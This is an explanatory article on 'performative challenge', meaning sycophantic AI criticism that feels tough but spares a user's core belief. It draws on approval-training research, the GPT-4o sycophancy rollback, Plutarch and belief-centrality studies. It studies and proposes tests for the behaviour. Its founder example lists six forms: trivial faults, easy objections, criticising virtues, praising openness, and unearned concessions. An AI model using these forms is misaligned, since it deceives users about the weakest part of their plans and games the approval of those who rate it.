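# Performative challenge: AI that satisfies the wish to be challenged while leaving core beliefs alone

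## Approval training, sycophancy and the wish to be challenged

Performative challenge is a failure that can arise when large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on human approval. The model gives an answer that feels like a challenge but leaves alone a belief it had reason to contest, because contesting that belief would have reduced approval. No study has yet measured the whole failure, but researchers have measured parts of it, mostly while looking for flattery and undue agreement. The way companies train these models gives reason to expect the rest.

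### How approval training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Its developers then train it to imitate good answers written by people or other models (supervised fine-tuning). By then it can hold a conversation, but it has not yet been trained on feedback about which of its own answers people like. Approval training adds that feedback. The classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works as follows.

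1. People read a question with two candidate answers and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a second model, the reward model or preference model, to those picks. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number. The wider the gap between two answers' numbers, the more confident the prediction that a person would pick the higher one.
3. The language model writes answers to fresh questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

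Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers use a reward model to score answers. Some skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs from step 1. Others have an AI judge pick the better answer, guided by written instructions. Best-of-N sampling is a shortcut that leaves the language model unchanged. It generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers like it because they can easily select more strongly for high scores by raising N.

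The evaluator is the person or model whose approval shapes the AI. It may be a user clicking a thumbs-up button, a paid rater, an overseer at the company, or a model that stands in for any of them. In every case the score predicts what somebody would choose, so it tracks the truth only as far as the people choosing can recognise the truth and prefer it.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means fitting an answer to what the evaluator wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Agreement alone isn't sycophancy, since users are often right. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test, under which an answer is sycophantic if the user has signalled a belief, a preference or a self-image, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer a worse guide to the truth. An answer can meet this test without containing a false statement,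 for example by giving unearned praise or leaving out a correction.

The best-known evidence linking sycophancy to approval training comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They first showed that sycophancy was common in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants often backed down from a correct answer when a user questioned it and asked whether they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also gave an argument warmer feedback if the user claimed to like it.

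They then checked whether human raters reward this sort of thing. Their material was 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowd-workers had marked the more helpful answer of each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, or closer to the user's own views. Each feature φᵢ took the value +1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer had more of it, and a regression estimated

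P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

where σ squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1, and the weight αᵢ records how far feature i sways the choice. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer won, though not always the strongest. The effect was modest. No single feature moved the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness helped an answer too.

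People often overstate this finding. Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised models for higher scores. Some forms of sycophancy grew during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, while best-of-N selection reduced others. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) re-examined the preference data with a measure that separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. Preferred answers were more agreeable than their rivals somewhat more often than they were less agreeable. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement occurred where agreement was warranted. But when users made invalid moral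 or interpersonal claims, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment.

Sycophancy also has sources other than approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy in three small open models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92% of what they would score after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a sizable part of the fine-tuning text came from larger commercial models that had been through approval training themselves, so approval may have affected the small models indirectly.

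An AI judge can introduce the same pressure even when no human rater prefers flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, yet the social harmony instructions favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained copies of a small model on 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to cause problems. These copies agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for copies whose judge rewarded the opposite of each value. The gap was small but widened steadily during training.

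Evaluators seem to prefer agreement weakly on average, but some seem to prefer it strongly on some subjects. The subjects matter more than the average for performative challenge, because it concerns the beliefs people are most attached to.

The most public case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The checks before launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed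 to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' response. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about a day. Users had at first approved of a model that OpenAI soon judged bad for them, although so much changed at once that we can't tell how much of the damage came from the thumbs data.

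### Where correction stops

Suppose that an evaluator holds a false belief and that approval is the only thing that corrects the system. When the evaluator compares an answer that contests the belief with one that leaves it alone, the first looks mistaken, so they pick the second. The reward model learns from that choice, and the language model moves slightly towards the error. Approval can fix mistakes that the evaluator notices but not those the evaluator shares, and it may introduce the shared ones into a system that started out right.

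The same goes for values. Raters in a society that accepted slavery would have given lower ratings to a chatbot that argued for abolition, and a model trained on those ratings would have learned to avoid the subject.

Sharma and colleagues came close to testing the factual half of this worry. They ranked 266 misconceptions by difficulty, treating those that Claude 2 rated more likely to be true as harder. Crowd-workers without internet access then chose between a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On the hardest items, it scored the endorsing answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. Across the whole set, it scored the endorsing answer above an unexplained correction 95% of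 the time.

So a correction can win approval if it comes with good reasons, which counts against the most pessimistic version of the worry. However, the crowd-workers were judging answers to somebody else's misconception, and the experiment measured how well approval works when evaluators don't know the answer. Evaluators defending their own beliefs would presumably do worse, though the experiment didn't test this.

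Some researchers expect the problem to compound over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models an assistant that stays fitted to a user's past preferences. It argues that the user comes to trust the assistant and use it heavily, which holds them to those old preferences. Sycophancy aggravates this by hiding the mismatch with their current preferences that would have prompted them to step in. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) makes the larger claim that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn from the result, until a population converges on falsehoods. Its real-world evidence is a lasting drop in the diversity of concepts in users' messages after new GPT versions came out, which does not show that anyone's false belief became harder to change.

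Approval is not the only signal used in training. OpenAI also rewards correctness, safety and conformity with its written rules of behaviour, and a program can check the answer to a maths problem whatever the user thinks of it. Such independent checks help where they exist, but there usually isn't one for a moral conviction or someone's estimate of their own talent. Rewarding checkable answers also doesn't reliably make a model less agreeable elsewhere. In one of the three open models that Yang and colleagues studied, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 percentage points, came during a final stage of training that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

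### The wish to be challenged

One proposed way around the limits of approval training relies on the fact that many evaluators want to hear when their beliefs are wrong. If that wish affects what they approve of, an answer that disputes a cherished belief can win approval by satisfying it. Approval training would then reward a system for challenging its evaluators, and correction could continue beyond what they currently believe.

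The wish to be challenged is a preference about one's own beliefs. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or be rid of a first-order desire. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug and also wants not to want it. Frankfurt (2005) later described the underlying capacity as one of stepping back, observing ourselves and perhaps wanting to be different. The 1971 essay also distinguishes second-order desires from second-order *volitions*, which are desires that a first-order desire actually drive what one does. Course notes from Pomona College illustrate the distinction with a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand it, but has no wish for the craving to move him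 to take anything. He has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. If we extend the idea to beliefs, one person who types "challenge me" may want criticism to change their mind, while another who types the same words may want to feel the force of criticism without changing their mind.

People do express something like a wish to be challenged. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, more than twice the share for any other value. But asking for the truth is not quite the same as asking to be contradicted, and 18% objected to AI that is biased or influences users' opinions, which would include AI that successfully challenges them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cautions that what people say they want may differ from what they prefer in use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*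 (2026) gives this some support. Its 500 participants talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) slightly disliked a chatbot more sycophantic than the baseline, which suggests that people like agreement only up to a point.

Models already behave differently towards people who signal that they want to be challenged. Across the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% when the user's message signalled little openness to disagreement and 14.0% when it signalled a lot. In the human preference data, the preference for validating answers was also stronger when users had signalled little openness. Anthropic reports a related pattern in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, with a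 sycophancy rate of 18% when they pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

All of this is somewhat encouraging for the proposed way out, but each message in the 14-model test contained a single marked claim, and the grader checked whether the model had challenged it. In a real conversation, the model can choose what to challenge. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a plan to quit a salaried job and open a bakery, and asks for brutal honesty. The plan depends on the belief that takings will cover the rent, but the rent is higher than any plausible takings. The chatbot could challenge that belief, or it could bluntly criticise the name, the opening hours and the colour of the awning, and add that few people are brave enough to ask for criticism like this. The second response may well leave the person feeling challenged, even though repainting an awning costs little. If evaluators who want to be challenged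 approve of the second response as much as the first, training on their approval won't make the model more likely to question the belief about the rent. Can such superficial criticism satisfy their wish to be challenged?

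## What counts as performative challenge, and the forms it takes

Superficial criticism can be hard to tell from honest criticism of small things, which people often need. Suppose a founder asks an AI to tear apart her business plan for a subscription meal-planning app. Nearly everything in the plan depends on the belief that customers will pay for the app. The plan also describes a trial in which 3 of 40 users subscribed when their free month ended. She needs 12 in 40 to break even. If that were the true rate, a trial of 40 people would produce three or fewer subscribers only about six times in 10,000. Unless the trial users were very unlike her future customers, the result is strong evidence against her belief.

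The AI's criticism is a performative challenge if it meets four conditions.

1. The evaluator rewards being challenged. The founder will think better of an answer that seems tough on her.
2. The response gives her the impression of a challenge.
3. The response spares a core belief that the system had reason to contest. Here the reason is the trial result, which is in the plan.
4. The choice of target follows what the evaluator would mind hearing, and not where her case is weakest.

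A core belief is roughly one that much else depends on and that a person would lose a lot by giving up. If the founder gave up this one, she could lose her company.

If the user didn't reward toughness, the AI would gain nothing by appearing tough. If the response didn't seem like a challenge, it would be ordinary sycophancy or an omission. If the core belief were sound, criticising smaller things would be fair. The condition about the choice of target excludes incompetence, and it is the hardest to establish because one answer can't settle it. An AI that complains about the app's name and ignores the trial may have misread the plan.

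Performative challenge doesn't require the AI to intend anything. It is enough if training for approval has left the model more willing to criticise names and launch dates than to question demand. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy in general as a pattern in a model's outputs, because researchers usually can't observe intent.

In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue for replacing the word "sycophancy" for models with "complacency", because a sycophant has motives. By complacency they mean a tendency to leave the user's claims unquestioned, which can arise from optimisation alone. They are right that no motive is needed, but "complacency" fits performative challenge badly because the AI questions a great deal. They propose measuring complacency partly by how rarely a model introduces counterarguments without being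 told to. A model that regularly volunteered harmless counterarguments would seem less complacent on that measure.

### The swap test

Researchers can test what drives the choice of target by keeping the evidence fixed, changing what the evaluator is attached to, and seeing whether the target changes.

We could give the AI the same plan and trial result twice. In the first version, the founder says she has told her family and everyone at her old job that people will pay for this app, and that she doesn't much care about its name. In the second, she says she has a tattoo of the name and would happily drop the subscription and look for another way to make money. The name is slightly hard to spell in both versions. The AI's main criticism could follow any of four patterns.

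| Main target when she is attached to "customers will pay" | Main target when she is attached to the name | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Payment | The AI follows the evidence (real challenge) |
| Name | Payment | The AI avoids what she would mind (performative challenge) |
| Name | Name | The AI misses the objection, or avoids it with everyone |
| Payment | Name | The AI attacks whatever she is attached to |

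Answers vary between runs, so a tester would need to run each version many times and compare how often each target came up.

An adviser might have an honest reason to change which beliefs to challenge, since people need little persuading to give up a belief they already hold loosely. But that reason would lead the AI to press harder on payment when the founder is attached to it, so it can't explain an AI that raises the subject only once she has stopped minding.

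*BASIL* (2025), which proposes a way to measure sycophancy, points out that a prompt altered to provoke sycophancy may also add valid evidence, in which case a changed answer may be a rational update. For example, a founder who says she is *certain* that people will pay may have talked to some of them. The two versions of the prompt should therefore differ in what she stands to lose, without suggesting that she knows more in one than in the other.

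More seriously, the AI may not need to be told what she is attached to. Most founders presumably want to believe that people will pay. A model trained on the reactions of many founders could learn to avoid the subject with all of them, and might still avoid it when one founder says she doesn't mind. The swap test would then miss the fault.

One remedy is to present the plan as somebody else's. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, did something similar with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models judged each post twice, once as a third party's account and once as the user's own. Depending on the model, between 27.7% and 46.3% of the critical judgments disappeared when the post was presented as the user's own, though the model could evidently produce the criticism in those cases. However, only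 the third-party version came with a request, which was to comment on the narrator's actions, and this may account for part of the gap. A cleaner comparison would ask for criticism both times.

The personal essay *I Trust LLMs More When They Tell Me I'm Wrong* (Willems, 2026) suggests a simpler test related to the swap test. It holds the facts constant, varies only the user's stated belief about them, and checks whether the answer follows the facts or the belief. This works when the AI gives a verdict on that belief. An AI that criticises the name and never mentions payment gives no verdict on payment to compare, so the swap test looks at which belief the AI contests.

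### Flattery by means of frankness

Some 1,900 years ago, the Greek essayist Plutarch described this kind of flattery in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* ("How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend", translated 1927). He wrote about men who made a living by pleasing the powerful. Frankness was supposed to be the mark of a friend, so the more ambitious flatterers learned to imitate it. Plutarch compared their frankness to the club carried by a sham Heracles in a comedy, which looks heavy but is hollow.

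Such a flatterer scolds the man he flatters over trifles. He flies into a rage about badly placed furniture or a neglected dog, but says nothing when the man neglects his children and insults his wife. Plutarch compares him to someone who uses a surgeon's lancet to cut the hair and nails of a patient with tumours. One of the Ptolemies, a king of Egypt, liked to be thought a scholar, and his courtiers would argue with him until midnight about an obscure word or a line of verse, but none of them opposed his cruelty.

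Other flatterers used blame to give pleasure. When the emperor Tiberius came into the Senate, one senator stood up, said that free men ought to speak frankly, and accused him of neglecting his health by working so hard for everyone else. Others accused people of the opposite of their real fault. A flatterer named Himerius abused the stingiest rich man in Athens as a reckless spender, and flatterers of savage rulers urged them to stop being so merciful. This last kind of criticism can worsen the real fault, because a miser who takes it to heart will become stingier.

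Plutarch also saw why a flatterer's frankness is worse than praise. He believed that wine was an antidote to hemlock, but that mixing the two before drinking carried the poison faster to the heart. Frankness is likewise the remedy for flattery, but it stops working when the flatterer supplies it. Asking for harsh criticism is an obvious precaution against a sycophantic AI, but the AI can satisfy that request too, with criticism that leaves the user's core beliefs alone.

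In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, the conspirator Decius is confident he can get Caesar to the Capitol, where the others intend to kill him, because he knows what Caesar likes to hear. Decius flatters Caesar by telling him that he hates flatterers, and Caesar "says he does, being then most flattered". People who ask an AI for criticism also present themselves as disliking flattery, and the AI can flatter that self-image while leaving their other beliefs alone.

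In his August 2026 blog post *Advanced AI sycophancy*, Sean Goedecke says he suspects that current models are getting better at flattering "smart, neurotic information workers", who find open praise distasteful. He argues that the best way to please such people is to disagree with them without making them feel stupid. Ideally, the model offers a counterargument that they can answer by clarifying what they meant, which confirms their view of themselves as people who appreciate rigorous criticism. If the objection were devastating, they would at best agree resentfully.

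His evidence is anecdotal. When he showed a model a draft whose argument ran from A to B to C, it would suggest starting with B. He would make the change and show the result to a fresh copy of the same model, which would sometimes praise it and suggest going back to A, B, C. It seemed to Goedecke that the model was producing superficial pushback for him to either smugly ignore or happily accept.

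That may be so, but the loop has a more ordinary explanation. A model asked for feedback tends to find some, and a fresh copy has no memory of the earlier advice. If both orders were about equally good, either suggestion would do. The story also doesn't show that the drafts contained a serious error for the model to avoid mentioning. It does show that the suggestions carried little information about the draft, which is a reason to distrust them whatever caused them. Goedecke presents all this as a growing suspicion and says he doesn't know whether the newest models are less sycophantic overall.

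### Six ways to leave a belief alone

The founder's AI can seem tough in several ways without mentioning the 3 in 40. The easiest is to list minor faults. It tells her that the font on page four is unreadable, that the competitor table leaves out two companies, and that an August launch is lazy. These criticisms may all be true, but she can fix the faults by Thursday.

The AI can also attack a conventional view that she already rejects. After she mentions that she doesn't want venture capital, it tells her that nobody in the industry dares to admit that raising money early ruins good companies. This sounds like an unwelcome truth, but it would be unwelcome to people who favor raising money early, not to her.

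Goedecke's suspicion concerns an objection designed to be easy to answer. For example, the AI writes, "I'd push back on that. Couldn't people just plan their meals in a spreadsheet?" The founder has been answering this question for a year and is happy to answer it again. The phrase "I'd push back on that" is a challenge signal, a feature that makes an answer feel like a challenge regardless of what it contests.

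The AI may criticize her for a virtue, as the senator criticized Tiberius: "Your biggest weakness is that you care too much about your users to ship anything imperfect." Or it may criticize her for the opposite of her fault. She has overestimated demand, but the AI tells her that she is thinking too small, that her price is too low and that her servers will collapse in the first week. Both criticisms assume that customers will pay. If she acts on them, she will spend more money on the assumption most likely to be false.

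The AI then praises her openness: "Most founders can't bear to hear this sort of thing. The fact that you asked puts you ahead of them." By itself this would be ordinary flattery, but after two remarks about fonts, it implies that the hard part is over and that she took it well.

The last form is the most deceptive, because the AI does name the core belief. It writes that three subscribers out of forty is a serious problem. The founder replies that the trial users all said they loved the app. "That's a really good point," the AI answers, "and it changes my view." Her reply shouldn't have changed its view, since most of those same users declined to pay. An objection followed by an unearned concession leaves the belief unchanged, so whether a response spares a belief depends on how the exchange ends. Conceding would have been reasonable if she had replied that a bug hid the payment page from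 30 of the 40 users. Three subscribers out of the remaining ten would be the 30% she needs, although ten people are too few to be sure.

Business researchers have found the same manoeuvre among executives. Ithai Stern and James Westphal studied which kinds of ingratiation help corporate leaders win seats on other companies' boards, and Mays (2010) summarised the results for the Kellogg School, where Stern taught. One of the seven effective tactics was "arguing prior to conforming", in which a manager resists the boss's opinion for a while and then says the boss has won him over. The tactics worked when the target didn't recognise them as ingratiation. This suggests that people can value agreement more when it seems hard-won, although the study looked at careers, not chatbots.

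An honest critic could write several of these sentences, since fonts can be unreadable and some founders do charge too little. The forms help readers know where to look, but only something like the swap test can show that the AI chose its target to suit the founder.

Performative challenge is also easy to miss if you rely on the usual ideas of what sycophancy looks like. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from highly sycophantic to highly non-sycophantic, and gave unsolicited counterarguments as an example of the non-sycophantic end. The spreadsheet question would count as an unsolicited counterargument. According to the description quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's classifier for sycophancy in real conversations checked partly for a willingness to push back, which an AI also shows when its challenge is performative.

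Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open agreement with a user's factual or logical errors. Only one dealt with implicit deference to the user's abilities, such as adapting feedback to an assumption about their competence. Goedecke's easy counterargument would probably count as implicit deference.

### Contrarians and plain flatterers

Reflexive contrarianism is disagreement regardless of merit. Willems observes that a critic told to find flaws will find them whether the proposal is strong or weak, so its objections are no more informative than automatic agreement. A contrarian AI might attack the founder's belief that customers will pay, and it would be right, but only by luck. The swap test can detect this in reverse, by keeping her attachment fixed and changing the evidence. If 31 of the 40 users had subscribed and the AI still attacked the belief just as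 fiercely, its criticism would not depend on the trial results.

An AI can have both faults, objecting to everything out of habit and having learned which objections people enjoy. Telling such an AI to be more critical would make it list more objections, but it still wouldn't mention the trial.

Plain flattery doesn't pose as a challenge. When the AI tells the founder that her plan is brilliant, she can see that she didn't get any criticism. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates exaggerated praise of the user from agreement with the user's false claims. Performative challenge needs neither. The AI can be rude to the founder throughout and never say that customers will pay, yet still leave her belief that they will unquestioned.

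### Hard cases

Suppose 31 of the 40 users did subscribe. The belief that customers will pay is still the core of the plan, and the founder still wants the AI to tear the plan apart. If the AI examines everything and criticizes only the August launch, it has done nothing wrong, because the launch date is now the weakest part. Attacking the core belief anyway would be what Bhattacharjee and colleagues call inappropriate pushback, a strong challenge to a valid claim. It would help if the AI added that it had checked the trial figures and found them convincing, because otherwise the founder can't tell whether it examined her central assumption or avoided it.

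Now suppose that only 3 subscribed and she asks the AI just to correct her spelling. It corrects fourteen mistakes and doesn't mention the trial. Perhaps it should have added a line about the trial, especially if she is about to remortgage her house. But she didn't ask for a challenge and the response isn't presented as one, so this is at worst a bad omission. If she had asked for brutal criticism and received the same corrections under the heading "Brutal feedback", there would be good reason to run the swap test.

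Good teachers often start with something small. Suppose a tutor reads an essay whose sources contradict its thesis. She first asks the student to check one misquoted sentence, and lets him discover from the rest of the page that the source contradicts his thesis. She starts there partly to spare his feelings. Plutarch would not have objected, since he thought people who are indulged in small matters more readily accept frankness about large ones. But he also wanted a friend to save frankness for what matters, as a doctor saves an expensive drug. He tells of a patient with an ulcerated liver who showed the physician Philotimus a sore finger and was told not to worry about it.

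The tutor's criticism is real because the student's feelings affect only the order of the tutor's remarks, while the evidence determines what she concludes. Her criticism therefore has to be judged over the whole lesson. This is hard to do with an AI because many users will read one response and leave. Until an AI raises the bigger problem, it also looks much like one that never will. It could remove most of the doubt by saying at the start that there is a bigger problem to come.

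The AI may also be unable to identify the strong objection. If the founder left out the trial and nothing else in the plan suggested weak demand, criticising the fonts may have been the best the AI could do. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* addresses the equivalent problem in factual questions by examining only cases where the model answers correctly when asked neutrally. Here, one could show the AI the complete plan as a stranger's and ask for its weakest point. If it names the trial, it could have raised the objection with the founder.

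If it doesn't, the natural explanation is ignorance, but training that penalised an objection often enough might also produce a model that no longer raises it with anybody. A tester with a copy of the model from before approval training could check whether that copy raises the objection. If it does, the trained model's silence looks like a result of what evaluators disliked. It would be odd to excuse the trained model for no longer noticing the problem. The 3 in 40 figure is still in the plan, so the system still has reason to contest the belief, even if neutral questioning can no longer bring the objection out.

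## Which beliefs are core, and how one could tell

An answer is a performative challenge only if it spares a core belief. A belief might seem core because many other beliefs depend on it, because giving it up would hurt, or because the person is very sure of it. These reasons often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

### Dependence, cost and certainty

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine compared all our beliefs to a fabric, which he later called a web, that touches experience only at its edges. When experience contradicts our beliefs, we have to change something, and because beliefs are logically connected, changing one means changing others, though we have some choice about which. We normally change as little as possible. If we walk down Elm Street and see no brick houses, we give up our belief that there are brick houses there and keep our physics.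 But Quine also held that anyone can keep any belief if they change enough of the others. Someone could still believe in the brick houses, for example, by deciding that they had hallucinated the street they saw.

On this view, a belief is core if giving it up would force changes to many other beliefs. Quine himself called a statement central when no particular experience bore on it more than on other statements, but counting the changes makes his idea easier to apply.

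In *Attitudes, Values, and Beliefs*, the social psychologist Milton Rokeach sorted beliefs into five kinds, from a core outwards. The outermost were matters of taste, such as which razor gives a better shave. He put beliefs about oneself, such as being intelligent, competent and kind, close to the centre. People keep these beliefs whatever others think of them, and would lose part of their identity if they gave one up. Rokeach expected a belief to resist change more when more of a person's other beliefs depended on it. In an experiment he described, hypnotic suggestion changed the innermost beliefs least, but changes to them affected other beliefs most widely.

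In *Belief Formation Organization and Change*, Wyer (2005) treats a belief as an estimate of how likely something is to be true, so a strong belief is one that the person thinks is very probable.

The founder with the meal-planning app shows that the three don't always occur together. She believes the app store takes 15% of each subscription. Every revenue figure in her plan depends on that number, but if somebody corrected it slightly, she would spend ten minutes on the spreadsheet and forget about it. She also believes the idea for the app was hers and not her sister's. No figure depends on that, yet she would hate to give it up. And she may be far from certain that customers will pay, and lie awake worrying about it, because the company depends on it and she has told everyone she knows.

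People can also be certain of a belief that is easy to give up and that no other belief depends on. Rokeach's audience in the 1960s could be quite sure that Jupiter had twelve moons, because astronomers said so. Astronomers have since counted more than ninety, and most people could accept the new number without changing their minds about anything else.

Performative challenge requires a belief that is painful to give up and that other beliefs or plans depend on. An AI loses approval by contesting such a belief because giving it up is painful. Sparing the belief matters because any error in it carries over into everything built on it. If the AI tactfully says nothing about whose idea the app was, it spares the founder's feelings and does her plan no harm. Users can also give lower ratings when the AI contests a belief they are certain of, but only because they don't recognise their mistake,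 which could happen with a belief about Jupiter's moons.

### A map of the founder's beliefs

Suppose that the founder holds these six beliefs, and that they depend on one another only as shown.

| Belief | What it rests on | What falls if she gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| People who love the app will pay for it | Her experience of customers | Four beliefs: enough customers will pay, break-even, the developer, August |
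| Enough customers will pay | People who love the app will pay for it | Three beliefs: break-even, the developer, August |
| The company will break even next year | Enough customers will pay | One belief: the developer |
| She can afford a second developer | The company will break even next year | Nothing |
| She should launch in August | Enough customers will pay | Nothing |
| The name is good | Her taste | Nothing |

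Objections to the name, the launch date or the developer affect only those details. An objection to the break-even date can sound much more severe. The AI might tell her that she has underestimated her server costs and won't break even for three years. She would have to give up the developer, but she could accept this and still believe that customers will pay. An AI could therefore criticise her finances harshly and at length without challenging that core belief.

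Two objections do challenge her belief that enough customers will pay. The trial result is direct evidence against it. Asking how many of the people who loved the app subscribed undermines her reason for believing it. She might find that question easier to hear, because it concerns a dull generalisation about customers. A tactful critic could start there, as long as they went on to discuss what follows from the answer.

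The generalisation has the highest count in the table, but it isn't what she told her family about. Only the belief that enough customers will pay scores highly both on dependence and on how hard it would be to give up. The counts could also change, because if she found another reason to expect payment, such as a survey, she could give up the generalisation and keep everything else. This is Quine's point about choice. A map shows which other beliefs *should* go if she gives one up, given her present reasons, but she may find new ones.

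### Measuring centrality in people

A tester can identify many of the core beliefs behind a business plan because the plan's reasoning is written down. Political beliefs come with no such document, so researchers have had to find other ways to tell which are central.

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, defined the less central of two beliefs as the one more likely to change when they conflict. Imagine a voter who likes a party and strongly favours a policy that the party also favours. Then the party reverses its position. Once the voter can no longer deny this, he can think less of the party or change his mind about the policy. Converse called the connections between beliefs constraint. Static constraint means that knowing one of a person's attitudes lets you predict others, and dynamic constraint means that a change in one attitude requires changes in others.

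Later researchers turned to network analysis. Brandt, Sibley and Osborne (2019), in *What Is Central to Political Belief System Networks?*, used seven waves of a New Zealand survey, with between about 4,400 and 18,300 people in each. Each attitude became a node. The link between two nodes was a partial correlation, which measures how far two attitudes go together after allowing for all the others. The simplest of their three measures of centrality, strength, adds up the sizes of a node's links:

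sᵢ = Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

where wᵢⱼ is the link between attitudes i and j. The other two measures were closeness, which is high when a node has short paths to all the others, and betweenness, which counts the shortest paths between other nodes that run through it. On all three, support for parties and labels such as "liberal" was more central than positions on issues, by 0.78 to 0.97 standard deviations. The two groups overlapped, though. Views on teaching the Māori language in primary schools were fairly central in every wave.

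These networks describe differences between people, as Brandt and his co-authors acknowledge. If voters who want carbon regulation also tend to like the Greens, the network links the two attitudes, even though a particular voter may never have connected them. *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (Cassario and Brandt, 2024) estimated each person's own network by asking four American samples of between 387 and 1,156 people questions of the form "Imagine that you support X. How likely is it that you will support Y?" An attitude's centrality for a person was the average strength of its links. Attitudes to parties were again the most central on average, but about a third of people had something else at the centre. So an AI that guessed a person's core belief from what is typical would often be wrong.

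Central attitudes were also more stable. In one sample, people answered again after a week, and their first answers predicted their second with a slope of 0.76 for relatively central attitudes and 0.59 for relatively peripheral ones. *Attitude importance and attitude change*, a 1988 study of American election surveys, similarly found that the attitudes people rated as more important to them changed less over time. Rated importance is perhaps closer than a count of links to what a person would lose by giving up an attitude.

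Experiments suggest that arguments can change central attitudes. Brandt and Vallabha (2023), in *Inter-attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*, tried to persuade about 3,500 Americans in three experiments and found no evidence that central attitudes were harder to change. A further set of studies, *Central attitudes in political belief systems are more resistant to change*, included persuasion experiments with 2,195 people. People had more negative thoughts and feelings about messages that attacked a central attitude and judged their arguments to be worse, but they changed their minds about as much as they did on peripheral attitudes.

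That combination is a problem for training on approval, because a rater may mark down an argument that would have shifted their view, and a model trained on these ratings would learn to stop making such arguments. This is an inference, since the experiments used persuasive messages, not AI answers to people who had asked for a challenge. Still, a low rating is poor evidence that a challenge failed.

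### Do small challenges add up?

Someone might defend the AI that criticises only the name and the launch date. If beliefs are connected, enough small corrections should eventually reach the core, and they may be easier to accept.

Converse describes an experiment that provides some evidence for this. The psychologist William McGuire scattered the premises and conclusions of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire, without telling the students who took it that the statements were connected. When they answered the same questions a week later, their answers were noticeably more consistent. Bringing connected beliefs to mind at about the same time seems to have been enough to make people adjust them.

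But corrections can also protect a core belief. In his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos argued that scientists working in a tradition treat some claims as a hard core, which they agree not to give up. They surround this core with a protective belt of further assumptions, and change something in the belt when a prediction fails.

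Keeping a core belief and changing an assumption around it can work very well. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. Mercury was also straying, so they looked for another unknown planet, which they called Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915.

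Lakatos thought it could be rational to protect a core, since a good theory may need time to deal with its early failures. He judged a research programme by the adjustments made to protect its core, calling it progressive if they led to new predictions that turned out to be true and degenerating if they only explained away one failure after another.

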